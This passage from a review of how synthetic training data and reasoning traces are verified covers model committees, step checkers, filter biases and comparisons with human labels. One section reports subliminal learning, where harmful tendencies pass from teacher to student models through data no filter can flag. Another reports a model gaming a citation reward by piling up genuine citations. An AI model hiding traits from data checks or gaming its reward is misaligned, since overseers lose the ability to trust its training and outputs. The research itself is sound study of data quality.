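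The final answer was right in 154 traces and wrong in 83. Of the 154, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only 2 of them. In 8 others the model was exploring an idea or later corrected itself, in 7 the false claim was a side remark, and in 7 a slip in the algebra or arithmetic did not affect the result. An outcome check would therefore pass a set of traces in which about one in six contains a false statement, but only about one in 77 has a broken argument. Both figures matter for training data, because a false side remark teaches a false fact even if the answer doesn't depend on it, though a corrected mistake may be harmless or even instructive.

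People found it much easier to agree that a trace contained an error than to agree where it was. In a pilot, six annotators independently reviewed the same 18 traces.

| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of annotators (pilot) | Agreement between physicists and the model debate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
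| Which step is the first false one | 43.4% | 51.4% |

Eight models then checked the traces, at first without a reference answer. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the traces. The table shows five of these models. A flawed trace here is any of the 107 with a false step, whether or not its final answer is correct.

| Verifier | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
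| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% |

On average, the eight verifiers identified the first false step in only 26.1% of the flawed traces, although the disputed labels account for some of these failures. They also did poorly on traces with right answers, which matter most after an outcome check. On average, they flagged about 52% of the 24 such traces with a hidden error and 35% of the 130 sound ones, so nearly four in five of their flags on these traces would be false alarms. The strongest verifiers did much better than average.

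Giving the verifiers the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. They flagged fewer of the sound traces (24% instead of 35%), and their detection rate on traces with wrong answers rose by about 30 percentage points. However, they detected 44% of the hidden errors instead of 52%, a drop that could be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would reach a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, higher than any of the eight verifiers achieved without the correct answer, but it would find none of the hidden errors.

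A wrong reference answer did more harm. When Yeadon and colleagues took traces with wrong answers and told the verifiers that those answers were correct, the share flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a verifier had identified the exact false step without a reference. It accepted the trace in 98 of those cases after seeing the false reference, compared with 2 after seeing the true one. Claude Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83.3% to 19.2%, so using a strong verifier does not prevent the problem. The same situation arises in synthetic data whenever the generator's label is wrong and its trace supports that label, which is a strong reason to hide the label from anyone checking the steps.

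### Judging each step

The verifiers in the physics test read a whole trace and named its first error, but a verifier can instead judge every step. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small or inexpensive models this way on 600 items from PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with redundant, invalid or incomplete steps. The models judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Giving the models the correct answer made a statistically significant difference in only one of 12 comparisons, and that difference was tiny.

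Rejecting a trace when any step fails is also a strict test of the whole trace. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18% of sound ten-step traces. Developers who filter traces this way therefore need to measure the false rejection rate for whole traces as well as for steps.

Developers can get cleaner step labels by producing them with two different methods and keeping only those on which both agree. For instance, one method might have a model read each step and look for errors. The other might have a model continue the solution many times from each step, and mark the step as bad if few continuations reach the right answer. The first method can miss a false statement that sounds plausible, and the second can't detect one that doesn't affect the answer. Agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone, but keeping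 only the labels they agree on discards many of the errors that only one method can detect.

In the physics study, when the physicists and the model debate both named a false step, they chose the same one only about half the time, so a developer who required agreement would lose about half of those labels. On the 19 traces where both methods and the final label agreed, blind verifiers found the exact step in 38.2% of cases, compared with 26.1% overall. The labels on those traces were probably more accurate, but the errors may also have been more obvious, in which case a verifier trained on them would see few subtle errors.

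### Verifying and repairing medical traces

*ReasonMed* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2025) checked traces on a much larger scale. It collected about 195,000 medical exam questions and had three models each write three traces per question, for a total of 1.755 million. A single verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, then received each trace with the question, the options and the correct answer. It checked whether the trace identified the important clinical details, considered every option, reasoned its way to the correct answer and got its medical facts right. It labeled each trace "Correct" or "Error" and gave a short reason. About 1.29 million traces passed.

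The number of traces that passed for a question determined what happened next.

| Traces that passed, out of nine | Next step |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | Qwen2.5-72B selects the best two |
| 2 to 4 | Qwen2.5-72B selects the best two, and GPT-4o-mini revises them |
| 0 or 1 | OpenAI's o1 writes or improves the traces |

For the revisions, GPT-4o-mini received the verifier's reasons for rejecting other traces on the same question, so it could correct or avoid those mistakes. The final dataset has 370,000 traces.

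This is a good use of rejected traces, since the reasons for rejection would otherwise go unused. But Sun and colleagues do not report how often the verifier was right. Their evidence of quality is that GPT-4o rated 1,000 traces at an average of 7.37 out of 10 before revision and 8.17 afterwards. They asked for an "exceptionally comprehensive" explanation in the revision prompt and rewarded completeness in the scoring prompt, so part of the increase may reflect longer answers instead of fewer errors. The pipeline also does not send revised traces back to the verifier.

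Although Sun and colleagues describe the system as multi-agent, each trace got only one verdict. The verifier was also one of the three generators, so it judged its own work in about a third of cases. The earlier evidence on self-checking suggests this is risky. The verifier was also given the correct answer, but in the physics study this did not help verifiers find reasoning errors in traces that reached the right answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they relied entirely on models for filtering and scoring, and that these models may have systematic errors.

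### Repeated checks by the same model

In *ReasonMed* the correct answers came from exams. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had no answers and used only one model, which wrote the solutions, checked them and then trained on those it accepted. For each question in mathematics, science or programming, a Qwen3 model wrote up to eight solutions, and each one had to pass three checks:

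1. The model reads only the solution and guesses the question. It then compares its guess with the real question, which should expose a solution to the wrong problem.
2. The model looks for false facts, miscalculations and faulty logic. The prompt tells it to lean towards accepting a statement when it is unsure.
3. The model judges whether the solution is complete and correct, using its own reasoning as a reference.

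In the strictest setting, the model repeated each check five times, and one negative verdict was enough to reject the solution. This took 20 model calls per solution and produced 15 verdicts.

Repeated checks help when a verifier's mistakes are random. If it misses an error half the time, five attempts will almost always catch it. But if the false claim matches what the model learned in training, the model will probably accept it every time. The rule can also reject sound solutions. If each verdict independently had a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound solution, 26% of sound solutions would fail.

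Lee and Liang do not report the filter's error rates, so the only evidence of its accuracy is indirect. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on solutions filtered in different ways and tested it on two mathematics contests.

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% |
| Solutions that passed a plain correctness check, five times | 64.7% | 43.7% |
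| Solutions that passed all three checks, five times each | 69.3% | 46.0% |

The full filter improved the scores by 8.4 points on average. The abstract's figure of 16.7 points for mathematics is the sum of the gains on the two contests. Asking three different questions seems to have worked better than asking one, although the full filter also used four times as many calls. Stricter filtering helped only when there were many solutions to choose from. With one solution per question, raising the repetitions from one to five lowered the AIME score from 63.7% to 60.3%.

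None of this shows that the accepted steps were sound. Lee and Liang warn that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

### Steps that several traces share

Another approach compares traces with each other. CRAFT, the method that Ling and colleagues propose, assumes that sound steps tend to recur when a model solves a problem several times, while mistakes vary. It works in three stages:

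1. A model writes five traces for the same problem. A program finds the terms that recur across their steps and removes steps whose wording has unusually little in common with them.
2. The model turns each trace into a graph in which every step is linked to the steps that depend on it. A program merges the five graphs and removes weakly supported links, along with any step that has no links left.
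3. The model writes a new trace, one step at a time, in the order given by the merged graph.

The method produces a new trace instead of judging an existing one. Despite the word "consensus" in its full name, it can keep a link that appears in only two of the five traces. Such a link can score up to 0.4, above the threshold of 0.3, while a link found in only one trace scores at most 0.2. A mistake that appears in two traces can therefore end up in the new one.

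CRAFT gave the most accurate answers in seven of eight comparisons with 12 other methods. With GPT-5.4-nano on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.2%, compared with 44.1% for a single ordinary trace and 57.6% for a majority vote over final answers. Agreement between traces explains only a small part of this improvement, most of which seems to come from reorganising and rewriting the solution. When Ling and colleagues ran the same procedure on just one trace, it scored 58.1%, compared with 60.6% for the five-trace version in that experiment.

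The evidence about the steps is weaker. CRAFT's traces scored higher than ordinary ones on automatic measures of grammar, fluency, closeness to the problem and lack of contradiction, but a false statement can score well on all four. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness, and that several traces may share the same wrong pattern on hard problems. This problem of correlated errors is likely to be worse here because all five traces come from one model.

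### Testing the trace on the student model

Researchers can also judge a trace by its effect on the model that will learn from it. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, took legal questions and answers from court documents and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning between them. They then gave each question and trace to the model they planned to train, which had up to K attempts to answer. They kept the trace if any attempt matched the known answer. The resulting datasets contain 2.73 million examples from statutory law and 35,965 from case law.

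The test is sensible because a trace that the student cannot follow to the right answer is unlikely to teach it much. It also requires no step labels. But Hu and colleagues do not report the value of K or the filter's accuracy, and the rule can be very lenient. With five attempts, a student that guesses at random will match the answer at least once 97% of the time on a yes/no question and 76% of the time on a question with four options, however bad the trace is. The answers in the case-law data average only 3.5 tokens, so lucky matches are a real possibility there.

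The student might also copy a conclusion stated in the trace, or already know the answer. A stricter version would remove the conclusion and compare the student's success rate with and without the trace. This would measure whether the trace helps the student answer correctly, but a trace can help even if it contains a false step.

Hu and colleagues checked facts separately, using a program that looks up every law a trace cites. It finds the most similar real provision in a database and compares the name, number and quoted text. They used the share of genuine citations as a reward during later training. In one experiment, keeping that reward on throughout raised the share from 54.2% to 93.4%, while the model's score for applying the right laws barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.9%. The model had learned to repeat genuine citations, and the number per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. A filter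 for training traces could avoid this weakness by rejecting any trace with a false citation, however many genuine ones it contains. A verifier would still have to judge whether a genuine law applies to the case.

### What each method would do with the stop-order trace

The false claim about the stop order is easy to miss because the answer and the arithmetic don't depend on it. The table shows the most likely result for each method.

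| Method | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Accepts the trace | The answer, 50, is right |
| Step-by-step judging | Rejects the third step if the verifier knows how stop orders work | The error is in a fact, and the arithmetic is sound |
| Agreement between two labelling methods | Discards the label for the third step | A reader may object, but continuations still reach 50 |
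| *ReasonMed*'s pipeline | Could reject the trace or accept it | The verifier looks for factual errors but also sees that the answer is right |
| *Self-Verified Distillation* | Accepts the trace if the model believes the claim | The same model wrote the claim, and repetition does not change what it knows |
| CRAFT | Removes the claim if only one trace makes it, but may keep it if two do | Links that appear in two of the five traces can survive |
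| Student-model test | Accepts the trace | The student can easily get from the trace to 50 |

The most reliable check would be a verifier that looks up how stop orders work. The answer doesn't depend on the claim about them, so the verifier's instructions should require it to check every factual statement as well as whether the reasoning supports the answer.

### The unchecked traces in the trading dataset

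In Pan and Liew's trading dataset, the committee checked only the questions and labels. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning traces afterwards, so the committee's agreement is no evidence that the steps the trained model would imitate are correct. People audited only 50 of the traces.

An outcome check would have added almost nothing, because GPT-4o was explaining an answer that was already fixed. Writing towards a known answer may even encourage weak arguments, since the model has to defend that answer even when it cannot find a good reason for it. An audit of 50 traces also cannot rule out a fairly common fault. If the 50 were a random sample and all were sound, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

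The same three verifiers could also have checked each factual claim in the traces, without seeing which option the label favoured. GPT-4o's traces ended in a trading plan, which could easily include a false claim about stop orders. The procedure could have caught such a claim only if it appeared in one of the 50 audited traces.

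## Faults that checks of single examples miss

A committee that judged every question, label and reasoning step correctly could still approve a bad dataset, because some faults exist only across many examples.

### Right answers in the same places

In Pan and Liew's trading dataset, the right answer was option A or B for 76.9% of the 1,400 questions and option D for 4.2%. A model trained on these questions could learn to favour A and B without learning anything about trading. Guessing at random between A and B would score about 38%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four options.

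Checking the questions one by one can't reveal that the right answers are unevenly spread across the letters, because a question isn't faulty just because its right answer is B. Counting the right answers reveals the problem quickly. If they were spread evenly, 50 random questions would include about 12 with the answer D, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000. Pan and Liew also found that many questions reused the same indicator settings, such as a 14-day moving average, which a model could learn as another shortcut.

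To remove the first bias, they repeated each of the 980 training questions with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The right answer appears in each position six times, so its position no longer gives information. They also varied the indicator settings, for example by replacing a 14-day RSI with a 21-day one.

But these changes also turn each wrong label into about 28 wrong training examples. When experts audited 30 of the dataset's labels, they disagreed with one. At that rate, 33 of the 980 training questions would have wrong labels, and the model would train on about 930 wrong examples. The share of wrong examples stays the same, but the model trains on each false answer repeatedly, in different positions, which probably teaches it the false claim more thoroughly.

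Changing the numbers could also make an answer wrong. A 21-day RSI might not show the same signal as a 14-day one, and the committee had checked only the original questions. Putting each question's options in one random order would address the position bias without any extra copies. Each position would then hold about 25% of the right answers, give or take 3 points, though the model would get less practice at ignoring the position.

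The trained model scored 82.4% on 210 test questions, compared with 76.7% for a version trained without the reordering and varied settings. The difference is only 12 questions, but it may understate the benefit because Pan and Liew did not reorder the options in the test, so a model that favours A and B could still gain from doing so. Another version, trained on the reordered questions but without reasoning traces, ended up choosing the same option repeatedly and still scored 46.2%. If it chose that option every time, that letter was the correct answer to almost half of the test questions.

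### Agreement favours easy and common items

Keeping only the items on which verifiers agree also tends to make a dataset easier. Suppose that 1,000 questions all have correct labels and 200 of them are hard. Three verifiers answer without seeing the labels, and the developer keeps a question only if all three answers match its label. If each verifier is right on 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent, the developer keeps about 686 easy questions and 43 hard ones. The share of hard questions falls from 20% to 6%. Shared errors would make the drop smaller, but hard questions would still be more likely to be removed.

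*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in programming data. A model wrote problems, solutions and tests, and the researchers kept a solution only if it passed every test. They varied the number of tests from one to four, and another model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. Requiring more tests removed a disproportionate number of the harder problems.

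Even a good filter would cause some of this loss, because models make more mistakes on hard problems. But this filter also rejected many good solutions. In a separate sample of 300 solutions, 49% of those that failed the model-written tests passed tests written by junior programming experts. Gureja and colleagues do not break this figure down by difficulty, so we can't tell how many of the rejected hard solutions were sound. Losing hard problems can matter for training. In another experiment, a model trained on data with 40% hard problems scored 6 points higher on average than one trained on data with 20%.

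Committees can have a similar effect on rare labels. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared paragraphs from company accounts with paragraphs from international accounting rules. The models decided whether each rule applied and, if so, whether the company's paragraph complied with it. All three agreed on 11,161 pairs. Human analysts labelled the other 8,837 without seeing the models' verdicts.

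| Label | Share of unanimous pairs (models' label) | Share of disputed pairs (human label) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 4.9% | 10.3% |
| Not complied | 39.3% | 15.8% |
| Not applicable | 55.8% | 73.9% |

Keeping only the unanimous pairs would discard 44% of the dataset but about 62% of the "complied" examples, which were already the rarest. The comparison is rough because nobody checked the unanimous labels, and the analysts often disagreed with each other on the disputed pairs they shared.

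One biased member can also determine which items the committee keeps. On the disputed pairs, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time. If it also favored that answer on the rest, pairs that did not apply or did comply were much less likely to get a unanimous verdict. That would help explain why "not complied" is so common in the first column. Pan and Liew avoided this kind of loss by keeping every question.

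### Tests labelled by the same committee

Pan and Liew's 210 test questions came from the same set of 1,400 as the training questions, so the same committee had checked their labels. Test accuracy therefore partly measures how well a model agrees with the committee. If the committee had a misconception about the RSI, the trained model could learn it from the training questions and then be marked correct for repeating it in the test.

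The audit's one disagreement in 30 suggests that about 7 of the test labels are wrong, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. With 7 wrong labels, a model that repeated all the committee's mistakes would score 3.3 points too high, and one that answered those questions correctly would score 3.3 points too low. Errors of this size could explain the trained model's lead over GPT-5.1, which was only 1.4 points, or three questions. They are much too small to explain its 25-point lead over the original Llama model.

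Choosing older models as verifiers does not solve this problem, because the trained model still learned from the committee's labels. Pan and Liew's second test, a trading simulation, avoids it by scoring models on their returns. But returns are also a flawed measure, because a reckless trade can make money.

SynthAVE has a similar weakness as a benchmark. Scarinci and colleagues accepted most of its labels because the committee agreed with the generator. If someone later tests one of the seven judge models on SynthAVE, its score will depend on labels it helped to select. Akasukpe and colleagues also warn that a score on their unanimous pairs measures agreement with the models' labels, not accuracy.

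The circularity may also be accidental. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, points out that a system can pick up parts of an evaluator's method through training data or shared rules of thumb, even if different people built the two.

Test sets chosen by agreement can mislead even if all their labels are right, because they leave out the difficult cases. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) cites earlier work showing that datasets limited to high-agreement items inflate classifiers' scores.

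### Traits carried by harmless-looking data

A model sometimes picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The researchers reported similar results for code and reasoning traces, and for harmful tendencies as well as preferences.

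van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main result and found that it varies a great deal. In their most striking case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name some of the animals their teachers preferred, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect.

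A content filter has very little to detect in these number sequences. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's sequences from neutral ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A committee asked whether a list of numbers was harmless and correctly formatted would rightly accept it.

Part of the signal may lie in the dataset's overall statistics. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This removed any pattern within the sequences but preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, and only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A slight excess of certain numbers would be nearly invisible in one sequence but could add up over thousands.

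The effect is much stronger when the teacher and the student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. In a larger search, Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually weak. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

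| Pythia teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer may be weaker in normal use.

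Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it largely disappeared when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model after updating all of its weights, so LoRA does not seem to be necessary.

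The risk is probably low for the trading dataset, because GPT-4o wrote the data and the student was a Llama model. Developers have more reason for concern when they give one copy of a model some special behaviour and then train another copy on data the first one wrote. These experiments gave the teachers strong traits on purpose, so they don't show how much of a model's ordinary quirks would pass to a student. They do show that removing every visible reference to a trait doesn't guarantee that the student won't acquire it.

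### Tests for the whole dataset

The easiest test is to count the examples by answer position, label, topic, difficulty and generator, before and after filtering. Topic counts are especially useful when a filter uses the same quality threshold for all topics. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) found that a single threshold shifted the mix of topics, because some topics tended to get higher scores.

Some label counts can only be judged against a human reference. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali social media comments, with instructions to answer "no" if they were unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models labelled only 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a human-calibrated reference. They often agreed with each other, but two models that each labelled a random 1.85% of comments as hateful would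 also agree 96% of the time. A random sample of 300 comments would contain about 28 hateful ones at the reference rate and about 6 at the models' rate, so even a small human-labelled sample would reveal the undercount.

Checking the lengths of generated answers can also reveal faults. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote correct and false answers in Turkish for other models to judge. A five-token limit meant for the judges' verdicts also applied to one generator and cut its false answers to a few words. One judge then appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, and a test with a different generator seemed to confirm an explanation for it. The gap disappeared once the limit was corrected. Ballı discovered the fault only by reading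 the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each generation setup and reporting their lengths before calculating any results.

To find out what a filter removes, a developer can have people label a random sample of rejected items and compare them with accepted ones. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generated pairs of conversations between users and AI agents, with one conversation in each pair meant to be better. Two models in turn could reject a pair if they did not prefer the intended one. Human majority votes on 150 pairs show how differently the two filters behaved:

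| Group | Pairs | People preferred the intended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the first model | 36 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second model | 10 | 80.0% |
| Kept | 104 | 84.6% |

The first model removed mostly bad pairs, while the second seems to have removed mostly good ones, though ten pairs are too few to be sure. Chang and colleagues also checked whether filtering had made the data easier and found that people's average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

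Rejected items can also reveal a biased verifier. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, a filter removed 22% to 63% of responses based on how they marked their answers. The verifier chose option A at a very different rate in the removed responses than in the kept ones, even though A was the right answer about equally often in both groups. The kept responses alone did not show the verifier's preference for A.

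However, comparing the groups does not restore what the filter removed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions about responsibility and blame because two experts disagreed on them. It reports the mix of questions and labels before and after filtering, but notes that the remaining questions represent only cases the experts agreed on.

Circular testing requires separately labelled test data. For the trading questions, that would mean:

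- choosing the test questions before the committee votes, so that disputed ones stay in;
- having at least two experts answer each question without seeing the label or the models' verdicts, and a third settle disagreements;
- reporting the scores on disputed questions separately, and allowing more than one answer where experts still disagree;
- taking some questions from textbooks and market periods that the training data does not cover;
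- balancing the positions of the right answers.

The test would also need to be larger. With 210 questions, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and reducing this to 2 points would take about 1,400 questions. Experts may not be able to label that many, but even a smaller independent set would show whether the committee's labels had distorted the results.

Models can influence a test even if people write all the labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for identifying characteristics of speakers from text, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find labels that might be wrong and gave people more of those items to relabel. The annotators did not see Claude's answers at first, and people decided the final labels. But Claude had helped choose the items it was later tested on, so the paper warns readers to consider this when interpreting Claude's scores.

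Finally, developers need records of which model wrote what. For each example, a useful record includes the generator's version and base model, its instructions and settings, the original label, each verifier's verdict and any human decision. Reordered copies also need a link to the original question, so that if an expert later finds a wrong label, the developer can correct all 28 copies. The records also let the developer find everything a generator wrote if it turns out to have had a faulty setting.

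For subliminal learning, the records show whether the generator and the student share a base model. They should also cover the generator's training data, if the developer has access to it. Tang and colleagues found that two generators could express a preference about equally strongly but pass on very different amounts of it, depending on how their training documents had presented the preference. A more direct test is to train a second student on data from a neutral generator and compare the two students' behaviour, but this can only detect traits the developer thinks to test for.

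## How committees compare with human labelling

Developers often judge a committee by how closely its verdicts match human labels, so the result depends on who supplied those labels. Crowd workers do small paid tasks on online marketplaces, usually without training. Trained annotators have a relevant education or have practised with written guidelines, and experts know the subject well enough to settle disputes. A committee that easily outperforms crowd workers may still fall well short of experts.

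### Crowd workers, experts and models on the same task

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of labels from crowd workers, experts and models. It used 640 items from four public datasets in which people had judged whether a generated summary, dialogue reply, factual claim or paraphrase was consistent with a source text.

Four models each labelled every item with four different prompts. Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of 400 items. Two experts separately relabelled items where the models had contradicted the original label, then discussed their differences. The table shows agreement within each group as Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

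| Group | Kappa on all its items | Kappa on disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Two experts working separately | (disputed items only) | 0.49 |
| The same experts after discussion | (disputed items only) | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The gap between the crowd workers' kappa of 0.07 and the experts' 0.85 is partly due to the experts' discussion, because people naturally agree more after talking through their differences. Before the discussion, the experts' kappa was 0.49, which is still far higher than that of the crowd workers, who agreed on disputed items no more often than chance, and somewhat higher than that of the four models. GPT-4's figures measure only how consistently one model answers reworded prompts.

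Besides producing agreement, the discussion corrected many errors that a single expert would have left in place. Of the changed labels, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed a contradiction the other had missed.

The crowd workers' labels were poor even though Nahum and colleagues rejected almost half of submissions for faults such as meaningless explanations. By majority vote, the workers labelled 75.8% of the items consistent, compared with about 37% in the original labels. Voting couldn't correct the error because most workers made the same kind of mistake.

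These workers had to meet only minimal requirements, so the result doesn't apply to all crowd labelling. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the crowd workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. Their agreement with each other was 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa, close to the experts' 0.58. But their ratings barely correlated with the experts', so good agreement within a group doesn't show that its labels are right.

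### How often the models' objections were right

For their main results, Nahum and colleagues averaged the probabilities that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave to each label across the four prompts. They counted an original label as wrong if this committee contradicted it and the experts agreed with the committee.

| Dataset | Labels the committee contradicted | Labels the experts found wrong |
|---|---|---|
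| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue replies (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Factual claims (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one case, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The generated reply said she was the nominee in 2016, but the dataset labelled it inconsistent. The committee gave a 98% probability that the reply was consistent, and the experts agreed.

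The percentages in the table correspond to 182 objections, and the experts upheld 84 of them (46%). They upheld more than two thirds of the objections where the committee gave its own answer a probability above 95%. A developer could therefore reasonably send every objection to an expert, but consider automatic relabelling only for the most confident ones.

The true error rates may be higher than the table shows, because Nahum and colleagues kept the original label without review when the committee agreed with it. The experts were two of the paper's authors. They saw neither the original label nor the committee's answer, which limits the risk of bias, but other experts might have disagreed with them about which examples were consistent.

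Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. A small classifier trained on uncorrected labels fell from second to eighth among nine models. Comparing a committee with unchecked human labels can therefore make the committee look worse than it is.

Nahum and colleagues also tested the effect of acting on the committee's disagreements with the labels without expert review. They trained small classifiers on the remaining examples from the four datasets, after either deleting the examples whose labels the committee contradicted with high confidence or reversing those labels. Performance rose by up to 4%, while deleting or reversing the same number of labels at random produced no similar gain. At high confidence, reversing labels worked better than deleting examples, probably because it kept the small training set intact. The reported gain may be slightly too large, because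 nobody had reviewed the test labels that the committee agreed with.

### Results with trained annotators

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are now old models, and crowd workers are a weak standard. For *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), Afzal, Matthes and colleagues paid master's students in science and engineering 16 euros an hour to compare model-written answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. On test sets of 1,000 items, the students' labels matched those of a single inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, 90.9% to 94.8% of the time.

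Since about half of the answers were correct, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.82 to 0.90. Afzal and colleagues reasonably treat the students as more reliable, but nobody adjudicated the disagreements, so some may be the students' mistakes. The task was easier than most verification because both the students and the model had a reference answer.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more difficult kind of judgement, using 800 claims that reviewers had made about scientific papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read the discussion between the reviewer and the paper's authors and judged how far it supported the claim. A person settled the cases where the models disagreed.

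Two annotators with a background in computer science labelled 300 of the claims by hand. The pipeline's labels matched theirs on 90.3% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.87. This was close to, but below, the annotators' kappa of about 0.96 with each other.

However, the 90.3% reflects human decisions as well as the models', because a person had to break the tie on about 40% of the 800 claims. If the tie rate was the same in the 300 audited claims and the person was always right, all the errors were in the other 60%, and the models were wrong on about 16% of the claims they agreed on.

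The labels also depended heavily on which evidence was used. When the same two models judged the claims from the paper itself instead of the discussion, with a person again settling ties, the resulting labels matched the earlier ones on only 175 of the 800 claims. The human audit covered the labels based on the discussion, so it shows that the pipeline usually read the discussion as people did, but not whether the reviewers' claims were true.

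### Mistakes in questions written by experts

Expert labels also need checking. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all of them, dividing the work between people and models:

1. Outside specialists judged each question, its official answer and its worked solution.
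2. Several models attempted each question eight times. A comparison with the official answers showed where the models and the key strongly disagreed.
3. Staff experts considered both kinds of evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they found no problem with its wording or answer.
4. For questions that seemed repairable, two separate teams of specialists proposed corrections. Models could suggest others, but staff experts chose the final version.

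| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the official answers were wrong. In the tests, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and mostly by 8 to 10 points on the full set of text-only questions. The overall gain was about a quarter as large, so about a quarter of the text-only questions probably had such a change.

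Some of the 689 questions are uncertain for reasons other than disagreement between experts. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so questions in other fields could remain uncertain. So could questions that needed an outside reference or a specialist the team didn't have.

Among the mathematics questions that failed the first review, reviewers judged 36.8% of the answers wrong and left few uncertain. In engineering and the humanities, they couldn't tell whether roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers were correct. A committee can help find wrong answers in mathematics, where an expert can confirm the mistake, but its votes are much harder to check in fields where experts can't reach a verdict.

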